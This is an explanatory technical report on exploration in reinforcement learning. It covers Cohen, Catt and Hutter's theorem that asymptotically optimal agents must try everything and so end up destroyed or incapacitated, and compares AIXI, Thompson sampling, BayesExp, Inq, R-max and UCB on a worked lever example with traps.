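# Curiosity Bonuses, Optimism and Forced Exploration: Do Deep Reinforcement Learners Share the Universal Agent's Pull Towards Danger?

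## Agents, rewards, exploration and traps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An idealized learner that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must try everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about its environment, such a learner therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Deep reinforcement learners, the practical kind that use neural networks, also have mechanisms that push them to try new things. Do those mechanisms lead them into danger in the same way, and does built-in caution counteract this?

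### Rewards, policies and values

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on and observes is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its *policy*, which may prescribe one action for each situation or assign probabilities to several. Most of the field works with Markov decision processes, environments in which the agent sees the full state and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Cohen and colleagues drop both restrictions. Their environments may depend on the entire history of the interaction, and they do not assume that the environment ever restarts.

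A good policy collects reward over the long run, so the agent needs a way to add up a stream of rewards that may never end. The usual device is a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how far off it is:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The *value* of a state under a policy is the average of this sum over everything that may happen from there on. The value of an action in a state, $Q(s,a)$, is the same average when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now, and one 44 steps away for less than 1 per cent. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, one can read $\gamma$ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at the next step,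 which gives an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ a planning horizon of roughly ten steps. For an agent that discounts in this way, a permanent loss reduces value by only a finite amount, and this amount is smaller when $\gamma$ is smaller.

Agents rarely know the true values and have to estimate them. A common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate for a state $s$ after each step by comparing it with the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$:

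$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves. If $s'$ turns out badly, $s$ loses value too, then the state before $s$, and so on. But some agent has to visit $s'$ first, because the rule can only update estimates from experience.

### Exploring and exploiting

An agent *exploits* when it takes the action with the highest estimated value and *explores* when it takes another action to learn more. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), an agent that explores too little makes poor decisions because it has seen only a small part of its environment, while one that concentrates on the parts it has seen too little of gives up immediate reward.

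The simplest compromise is ε-greedy, which exploits most of the time and picks an action at random with a small probability ε. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent takes the action with the higher estimated value 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. A worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* shows that these proportions are the same whether the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1. Boltzmann exploration ties an action's probability to the exponential of its estimated value. At a temperature of 1, it picks the worse action 45 per cent of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. A low estimate therefore protects the agent under Boltzmann exploration but hardly at all under ε-greedy, and under both rules the agent must already have the estimate.

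Methods of this sort are *undirected*, meaning that they rely on chance and don't track what the agent has yet to learn. *Directed* methods do track this, for instance by adding an exploration bonus to the task reward. The learner computes this bonus for itself, and it draws the learner towards unfamiliar experience. Amin and colleagues criticise random exploration because it can repeatedly select unsafe actions, especially in robotics. Directed exploration isn't necessarily safer. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out that ε-greedy makes no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, but they suspect, without having tested it, that a strategy which pursues one coherent exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than random moves.

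### What neural networks add

In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Camera images and game screens have far too many possible states for a table, which would also be wasteful because an entry for one screen carries no information about another that differs by a single pixel. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers, which takes a description of the state and outputs either estimated values or the probabilities of the actions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) states the assumption behind this approach, that similar states have similar values and call for similar policies. Where this assumption holds, the network's estimates are of some use even for states the agent has never visited.

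A drawback of using a network is interference, which means that correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for many others, whereas correcting one entry in a table leaves the rest unchanged. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), interference can speed up learning when the states are alike, but it makes exact convergence difficult.

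Generalization makes it harder to say what an agent has not yet tried. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, remark that an agent in the real world will likely never see exactly the same state twice, so a simple count of visits would make every state look new. Generalization also lets an agent learn about a danger without encountering it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about states and actions before it visits them. For example, a robot that has skidded on one wet floor can assign a lower value to the next one.

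The same mechanism can also wrongly give a favourable estimate to a lethal state that resembles a harmless one. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues assume only that knowledge carries over between similar states and becomes less reliable as the similarity weakens. The agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem cannot rely on similarity even that much, because their guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, including those where things that look alike behave differently.

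### Ergodic environments and traps

An *ergodic* environment is one in which the agent can reach every state from every other state by some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this informally as an environment where any mistake is eventually forgiven. A *trap* is a set of situations that the agent cannot escape and in which it does badly. The second condition is needed because a state that gives high reward forever could also be inescapable, but the agent would have no reason to leave it.

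Some textbooks define "ergodic" more strictly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition under which every fixed deterministic policy must lead the agent into the same set of recurring states. Two rooms with an open door between them do not meet this definition, because one possible policy is to stay in the current room. They do meet the weaker condition that some policy leads from each room to the other. Theorists call environments that meet the weaker condition *communicating*, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) contains several examples that are not ergodic in the strict sense. Moldovan and Abbeel, like Cohen and colleagues, use "ergodic" for the weaker property, and this report does the same from here on.

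An agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell them apart in advance. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, but trying neither means missing the high reward. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and no algorithm can solve it without prior knowledge or help. A theorist who wants to prove that an algorithm will do well must therefore rule the problem out. The most common way is to assume that the agent can make up for any error later, even though many errors are irreversible. Under that assumption, trying everything reduces reward for a while but not in the long run.

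According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or not, that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) states this as a premise. The technical form is a finite *diameter*, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. Other work assumes that the agent is returned to its starting point every so often. The assumption can also be implicit in how performance is measured. If an agent is compared only with the best possible performance *from its current state*, then an agent caught in a trap counts as a success, because every action there is equally good. Cohen and colleagues use this lenient measure, and their agents still end in disaster.

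Assuming ergodicity makes exploration easy to design, since an algorithm can favour the states it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel object to treating ergodicity as a harmless technicality, because it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent, and a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly does not recover on its own.

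The objection has less force in games and simulators, where much deep reinforcement learning takes place. There, an agent that reaches a terminal state earns nothing more in that episode, and then a new episode begins. Amodei and colleagues note that in an Atari game the worst that can happen is some lost score or damage, whereas in the real world a bad action may destroy the agent or leave it stuck. They add that engineers often hard-code safeguards, such as a fixed routine that takes over whenever a helicopter comes too near the ground. This works as long as the designers can list in advance the few things that might go wrong.

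A trap can be serious even if an agent is unlikely to fall into it on any one attempt. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1 per cent of trips; the safe route takes 20 steps. The robot earns about 89 points per trip on average by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. But only about 37 in 100 robots taking the direct route would survive their first hundred trips, and in the long run almost surely none would, so the average over many robots on one trip is a poor guide to what happens to one robot over many trips.

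### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent's uncertainty about what an action will do can be *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from randomness that no data can remove, or *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of each. Someone who studies past coin tosses still can't know whether the next will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

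The line between removable uncertainty and randomness is less sharp than the example suggests, because what counts as removable depends on what the learner can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the learner sees one feature but separate when it also sees a second, so the apparent randomness came from a missing measurement. The distinction is still useful to an agent deciding whether to explore, because exploring can yield knowledge only where the uncertainty is epistemic, or removable.

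### The lever

A small example lets us compare exploration rules numerically. At each step, an agent either stays, for a reward of 0.5, or pulls a lever. The example has two versions.

| | SURE-TRAP | RARE-TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for a pull | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a pull leads into the trap | certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reward in the trap | 0 forever | 0 forever |

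In RARE-TRAP, an agent that pulls and escapes the trap faces the same choice again at the next step. Nobody resets the agent in either version, and no policy leads out of the trap, so neither environment is ergodic. The discount factor is 0.9. To keep values on the same scale as rewards, one multiplies the discounted sum by $1 - 0.9$, which for a constant discount factor is the normalization that Cohen and colleagues use. Staying forever is then worth

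$$(1-0.9)\times(0.5 + 0.9\times 0.5 + 0.9^2\times 0.5 + \dots) = 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5.$$

An agent that knew the rules of either version would never pull the lever, because staying gives more immediate reward and carries no risk. (The delivery robot faces a harder choice, because its dangerous route gives more reward per trip.) The agent at the lever starts without knowing the rules, so any pull comes from how it handles uncertainty.

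The agent's uncertainty about which version it faces, or whether the lever hides some large reward instead, is epistemic. In SURE-TRAP, a single pull would remove this uncertainty but forfeit all later reward. RARE-TRAP also has aleatoric uncertainty, because even an agent that knew the odds exactly could not tell which pull would be fatal. Experience gives little warning there, since an agent has a 61 per cent chance of pulling the lever 500 times without harm. Its data would then show only that each pull gives a reward of 0.4.

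## Why an agent guaranteed to become optimal everywhere must try everything

An agent that does not know its environment must learn about it before it can act optimally. Theorists therefore require only that the agent act optimally in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter gave this requirement its usual form in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), and Cohen and colleagues derive their result about destruction from it. Their result concerns *computable* environments, where a program can calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of each next observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. A *universal agent* is an idealized agent that considers all such environments possible.

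### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Let $h_{<t}$ be the history of the interaction before step $t$. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of following policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ from that point on, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could reach from the same point. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment $\nu$, the gap between the two closes:

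$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big] = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap closes:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\big] = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

A weakly optimal agent may therefore go on making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them shrinks to zero. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. An agent that takes the worse action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies the weak definition in this environment but not the strong one, because its expected reward falls below the optimum again at each of those steps.

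Both definitions use the lenient comparison with the best the agent could do from its current situation, so an agent that has pulled the lever in SURE-TRAP counts as optimal because its own value and the best attainable value are both 0. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself on the first step also meets the definition. *AIXIjs* (2017), Aslanides's account of a software testbed for universal agents, concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure where traps exist.

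Asymptotic optimality is a lenient standard, but Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the alternatives and found it to be the only criterion that is attainable, nontrivial and independent of a prior. A stricter standard, which compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy could have earned from the very beginning, is unattainable because of the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Pareto optimality requires only that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, and every policy meets that requirement in the class of all computable environments. Maximizing expected reward under a prior belief is attainable, but which policies count as optimal then depends on the prior.

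An agent that never pulls the lever in SURE-TRAP also has a gap of 0, because staying is the best policy there. An asymptotically optimal agent must pull the lever only because the same policy has to succeed in *every* computable environment, including those that look exactly like SURE-TRAP until the agent pulls it.

### Why decaying random exploration is not enough

In a universal agent's world, an action that has produced no reward in a thousand tries may later start to produce it. Leike gives an example in which a path to high reward opens at some unknown step $k$ and is several steps long. An agent that stopped checking before step $k$ would never discover the path. An agent guaranteed to become optimal therefore has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. With a discount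 factor of 0.9 and a cut-off of 1 per cent, the effective horizon is 44 steps.

Exploration must also become rarer, or the agent would keep losing reward and the gap would never close. One compromise is ε-greedy exploration at a falling rate, such as with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Since $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, the agent explores infinitely often even though its exploration probability goes to 0. Only a policy that uses chance can combine the two in this way, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

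But Cohen and colleagues point out that this schedule can miss opportunities that arise only at exponentially rare times. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent explores at those steps on average only $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$ time over an infinite life, and there is a 29 per cent chance that it never does. A slower decay would catch this opportunity but could miss rarer ones. The schedule also fails when a discovery takes several exploratory steps in a row. The chance of exploring at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ is $1/t \times 1/(t+1)$, which sums to 1 over all $t$, so on average the agent explores twice in a row only once.

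### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

The agents that do succeed in general environments are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior probability for every environment it considers possible and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. They differ in how they decide when to explore.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs. The agent acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. If the sampled environment offers more reward than the true one can give, the agent follows the policy that should earn that reward and discovers that it doesn't. As long as an environment keeps some probability, the agent will eventually draw it and act on it. Cohen and colleagues classify Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike proves a slightly different property, that the *expected* gap goes to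 0, and leaves the weak version open.

BayesExp and Inq explore according to *information gain*, which measures how far new observations change the agent's beliefs. If $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the probability the agent gives to environment $\nu$ after history $h$, then the information gained from a further stretch of history $h'$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}.$$

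This is the KL divergence from the new beliefs to the old, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An agent can calculate how far it expects its beliefs to move under each plan, even though it cannot predict the direction.

BayesExp compares the largest expected information gain with a threshold that falls towards 0. If the gain exceeds the threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy for an effective horizon. Otherwise it follows the policy with the highest expected reward for one step. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so it explores less and less often. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

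Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each being the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The cap is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each step of a two-step one. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so it completes any particular two-step expedition with probability at most 1/144. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper explains this apparent inefficiency: an agent locked into long expeditions would see its value plummet again and again. As the information runs out, Inq's exploration probability goes to 0, and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal provided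 that it does not become ever more farsighted.

The same paper compares the three agents in simulated grids with a single reward dispenser and no traps. On a 10-by-10 grid, they performed about equally well. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than the Thompson sampling agent, probably because it moved at random whenever the dispenser in its sampled world lay beyond its six-step planning horizon. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to head for unvisited cells.

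Information gain as defined here ignores reward. Starting from the same prior beliefs, an agent learns as much from finding out that an action is fatal as from finding out that it is wonderful. A Thompson agent does maximize reward, but only in the world it has just sampled, and the fatal action may be the best one in that world.

### One more try might bring heaven

The lever example illustrates the core of Cohen, Catt and Hutter's argument. In another environment, HEAVEN-LEVER, staying still gives a reward of 0.5, but pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 forever. Until the first pull, the agent's experience is the same as in SURE-TRAP. So if an agent has a 10 per cent chance of never pulling the lever in SURE-TRAP, it has the same chance in HEAVEN-LEVER. If it never pulls there, its reward stays 0.5 below the optimum on average, so the agent is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. A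 weakly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull the lever with probability 1 in HEAVEN-LEVER, and hence also in SURE-TRAP.

This argument does not depend on how likely the agent thinks HEAVEN-LEVER is. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test such a possibility.

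The general argument needs one assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. The agent can still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that receives 1 on every second step and 0 in between never has a value above 0.53. The assumption excludes near-maximal reward for almost all of the agent's effective horizon. An agent in that position would have nothing better to look for and could stop exploring.

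The Try Everything lemma holds under this assumption. It covers any plan that a program could carry out and any recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow the plan from that situation infinitely often, for any given number of consecutive steps. For a one-step plan, the proof is as follows.

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that the situation keeps recurring but the agent tries the plan only, say, six times and never again.
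2. Construct an imaginary environment that copies the true one exactly until the seventh try and gives a reward of 1 at every step after it. This environment is computable, because a program can recognize the situation and count the tries.
3. The agent never makes the seventh try, so its experience, and therefore its behaviour, is the same in both environments.
4. In the imaginary environment, the best attainable value is 1 every time the situation recurs, since one more try would bring maximal reward forever. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
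5. The gap therefore fails to close in a computable environment, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

The same reasoning shows that no finite number of tries is enough, not just six. The argument extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent carries out the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, it keeps reaching points where one more step would complete the plan, and the one-step argument applies to that step.

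The lemma describes *forced exploration*, which is exploration an agent must do to meet a stated guarantee of optimality, however much it expects to lose by exploring. After 10,000 pulls in RARE-TRAP, each with a reward of 0.4, the agent still has to pull again at some point, because an environment in which pull 10,001 leads to heaven is computable and fits everything the agent has seen.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

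To connect trying everything to destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and a plan of some fixed length, when started in that situation, causes the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ above 0. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent no longer has any recognizable opportunity to cause it.

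Their first theorem is that, given No Heaven and a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event stays accessible, the Try Everything lemma implies that the agent carries out the relevant plan infinitely often. Each separate attempt multiplies the chance that the event has not yet happened by at most $1-\varepsilon$, so after $n$ attempts this chance is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to 0.

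In RARE-TRAP, the event is falling into the trap and the plan is a single pull. The agent's chance of survival drops below 1 per cent by 5,000 pulls and is 0 over infinitely many pulls.

The theorem applies to every event, good or bad, but the paper's title comes from the event "the agent gets destroyed". The paper deliberately leaves destruction undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that nothing the agent does affects what it observes. The theorem only needs some set of histories to match the description. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, the paper calls the agent *incapacitated*, because a person or an autopilot with no way left to destroy itself has lost much of its normal capacity to act.

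The second theorem, which covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, is slightly weaker. Such an agent can ignore situations that become ever rarer, because the resulting loss vanishes when averaged over time. The lemma therefore applies only to situations that recur *regularly*, meaning that the share of the agent's time they take up does not shrink to 0. It follows that every event happens or stops being regularly accessible. The theorem applies to a lever that is always within reach, but not to a door that opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

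Four years earlier, Leike had argued informally that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because there might be treasure inside. Cohen and colleagues proved this and stated the assumption the proof needs. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the Try Everything lemma even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

### How far the theorems reach

Neither theorem gives a time by which the agent is destroyed. Asymptotic optimality concerns only the limit, so an agent could behave with perfect caution for its first billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Even an agent that keeps exploring can take an extremely long time to come to harm. An agent in RARE-TRAP that pulls with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ is certain to end up in the trap eventually. But on average it pulls only about 21 times in its first billion steps, which gives it a 2 per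 cent chance of having been caught by then. The chance reaches one half only after roughly $10^{300}$ steps. For a machine with a limited working life, the danger depends on the rate of exploration, which the theorems don't specify.

The result is also limited because it allows incapacitation as an alternative to destruction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. A learner in a simulator that resets after every failure satisfies the theorem trivially if no action can end its operation for good. The result is meaningful only in what Cohen and colleagues call dangerous environments, where destruction remains possible.

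The range of environments the agent considers possible matters more for practical learners. The proof depends on an environment that behaves normally six times and turns into heaven on the seventh. If the agent may rule this environment out, the contradiction disappears. An agent that knows the lever's behaviour never changes can stop testing it after enough pulls, and one that knows no pull leads to more than 0.4 need never touch it. According to the paper on Inq, simple methods such as ε-greedy are asymptotically optimal in Markov decision processes, where there are far fewer relevant possibilities.

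Cohen and colleagues justify the wider class of environments by arguing that the real world is not a fully observable Markov process with finitely many states. If their result held only for such processes, one could hope that the difficulty would go away as AI advanced. Their work on Inq gives the example of a chatbot, which never returns to the same state as a conversation progresses. This is a good reason to doubt guarantees that assume a small, repetitive world, but it does not show that any machine has the guarantee the theorems require. No computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so no program that runs on a real computer satisfies the conditions of the first theorem. Whether a practical learner seeks out traps depends on its exploration rule, and has to be settled separately for each rule.

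### AIXI may stop exploring

An agent that considers every computable environment possible need not try everything. AIXI, Hutter's best-known universal agent, starts from a prior over computable environments that favours simple ones and always chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring.

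Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a scaled-down version that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 always gives 0, and a probability of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/4 to action 1 giving a reward of 1 from the start.

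If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to action 0, which leaves a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

which is more than 0.5, so the best policy includes some exploration early on.

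Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This refutes every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even on the generous assumption that in every remaining case the action would start to pay immediately, another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

Staying with action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent never explores again. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 200, the agent will never get it.

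This is why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Orseau proved that the failure affects every Bayes-optimal agent whose class of possible environments includes all computable ones. He called it the "good enough effect" because at some point the agent judges its current policy good enough. Sunehag and Hutter note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that a Bayesian agent can fail even when there are finitely many environments, all deterministic, and it considers every one of them possible. Cohen and colleagues regard AIXI's behaviour as reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

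However, AIXI's restraint is only as good as its prior. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will probably lead to a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent expects more than a small amount of reward from that policy, it sticks to it, however mediocre it is, and never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief. A prior can also err in the other direction, since an agent convinced that heaven lies behind the lever will pull it.

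### The lever under each rule

Suppose the agent at the lever considers only SURE-TRAP and HEAVEN-LEVER possible and gives HEAVEN-LEVER probability $p$. It learns nothing by staying, so $p$ doesn't change until it pulls. A Bayes-optimal agent values a pull at $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$ and staying at 0.5, so it pulls only if $p$ exceeds 0.5.

The other agents behave differently at $p = 0.01$, when the agent is 99 per cent sure that the lever is a trap. Pulling the lever would reveal whether it is one, and the expected information gain is about 0.08 bits.

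| Rule | What the agent does at $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never pulls |
| Thompson sampling | Has a 1 per cent chance of pulling each time it draws an environment |
| BayesExp | Pulls once its falling threshold drops below 0.08 bits |
| Inq, with $\eta = 1$ | Pulls with a probability of at least 8 per cent at every step |

A Thompson agent that draws a new environment every 44 steps would last about 4,400 steps on average. Inq would have less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of lasting 100 steps. A smaller $p$ delays the pull but does not prevent it, since any probability above 0 leaves the agent something to check. If the lever is in fact the trap, each of these three agents ends up in it with probability 1.

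The Bayes-optimal agent also takes into account how much reward it would lose from a failed pull. If the lever at worst gave no reward for a single step, as action 1 does in Cohen and colleagues' example, a pull would be worth $p + 0.45(1-p)$, and the agent would pull whenever $p$ exceeded 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The trap raises this threshold to 50 per cent. For an asymptotically optimal agent, the threshold is 0 in both cases.

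## Optimism and rewards for rarely visited states

Deep reinforcement learners don't have to succeed in every computable environment, but they still need an incentive to try alternatives to a familiar action that yields moderate reward. One systematic way to provide it is *optimism*, which means acting as if whatever is uncertain were as good as the evidence allows. The agent then either collects the reward it expected or gets data that corrects its guess. The bonuses that deep learners receive for rarely visited states descend from R-max, UCB and MBIE-EB, three algorithms built on this principle.

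### R-max, UCB and MBIE-EB

Brafman and Tennenholtz published R-max in 2002 for environments small enough to fit in a table. The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold $m$, the agent assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward at every later step. After that, it uses the averages it has observed. The agent follows the best plan for this partly imaginary environment, which leads either to high real reward or to an action it has tried fewer than $m$ times in that state.

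UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is a method for bandit problems. In these, an agent chooses again and again among slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. In the standard version, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward of } a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

at step $t$, where $N(a)$ is the number of times it has tried $a$. The average of $N$ random rewards is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so the second term works as a margin of error. The factor $\ln t$ widens the margin slowly for actions the agent neglects. Without it, a good machine that paid badly on its first few plays might never get another chance. The reward that UCB loses in comparison with always playing the best machine grows only logarithmically with time.

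Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB (2008) carries the margin of error over to environments with states. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent plans with its observed average rewards $\hat R$ and observed transition frequencies $\hat P$, and adds a bonus:

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[\hat R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[V(s')\big] + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}\Big]$$

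The *bonus weight* $c$ sets how much ordinary reward the agent will give up for unfamiliar experience. Because the bonus is part of the value, it spreads backwards to earlier states as ordinary reward does. The agent may therefore pass through many familiar states to reach something it has rarely tried.

The square root matters for the guarantee. Bellemare and colleagues cite Kolter and Ng's proof that no algorithm whose bonus stays below some multiple of $1/N$ is guaranteed to behave near-optimally. Such a bonus shrinks so fast that the agent may settle on a poor policy before it has enough data.

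### What the guarantees assume about mistakes

UCB's guarantee depends on a setting in which every slot machine remains available after each play, so a bad choice wastes only that play.

R-max and MBIE-EB operate in environments with states, some of which may be traps. With high probability, both algorithms act near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps, and this limit grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. But "near-optimal" again means close to the best the agent can do from its current position, so Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, caution that such bounds do not directly guarantee good performance. An R-max agent in SURE-TRAP that already knows the reward for staying values the untried lever at 1 and pulls it on the first step, which counts as a single mistake.

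Sunehag and Hutter conclude that the bounds are more directly meaningful where the agent can always recover. Bounds on the total reward lost require that assumption. For UCRL2, a relative of UCB for environments with states, the bound grows in proportion to the diameter, which is infinite in the lever example because no policy leads out of the trap. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) also relies on recoverability to show that the total reward lost by a Thompson agent grows more slowly than time.

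*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) extends its criticism of ε-greedy to R-max, because an agent that is optimistic about unexplored actions makes no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. An R-max agent gives every untried action the same value, whether it is harmless or fatal.

Optimism is different from seeking out danger. According to Sunehag and Hutter, an optimistic agent checks whether a policy is as good as it might be, but does not try to find out whether something is bad or very bad. They give the example of one option with a return between 0 and 0.3 and another with a return between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent in a phase of pure exploration would pick the first because it is more uncertain. An optimist would ignore the first because its best case is worse than the second's worst case. However, the optimist would prefer a third option between 0.2 and 0.85 to both, accepting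 a possible return of 0.2 for a best case only 0.05 higher than the second's.

### Optimistic agents in general environments

R-max and its relatives assume that the agent sees the full state. Sunehag and Hutter dropped this assumption, which brought optimism into the setting of universal agents. Their simplest agent, from *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. It then proceeds as follows.

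1. Among the environments that fit the history so far, it picks the one in which some policy attains the highest value.
2. It follows that policy until an observation contradicts the chosen environment.
3. It strikes every contradicted environment off the list and picks again.

This agent eventually acts optimally at every step. The list is finite, so contradictions must eventually stop. After that, the agent receives the value that its chosen environment predicts. This value is at least as high as the best attainable value in the true environment, because the true environment is still on the list and the agent picked the most favourable entry. The agent may keep believing in a false environment forever, but this does not reduce its reward.

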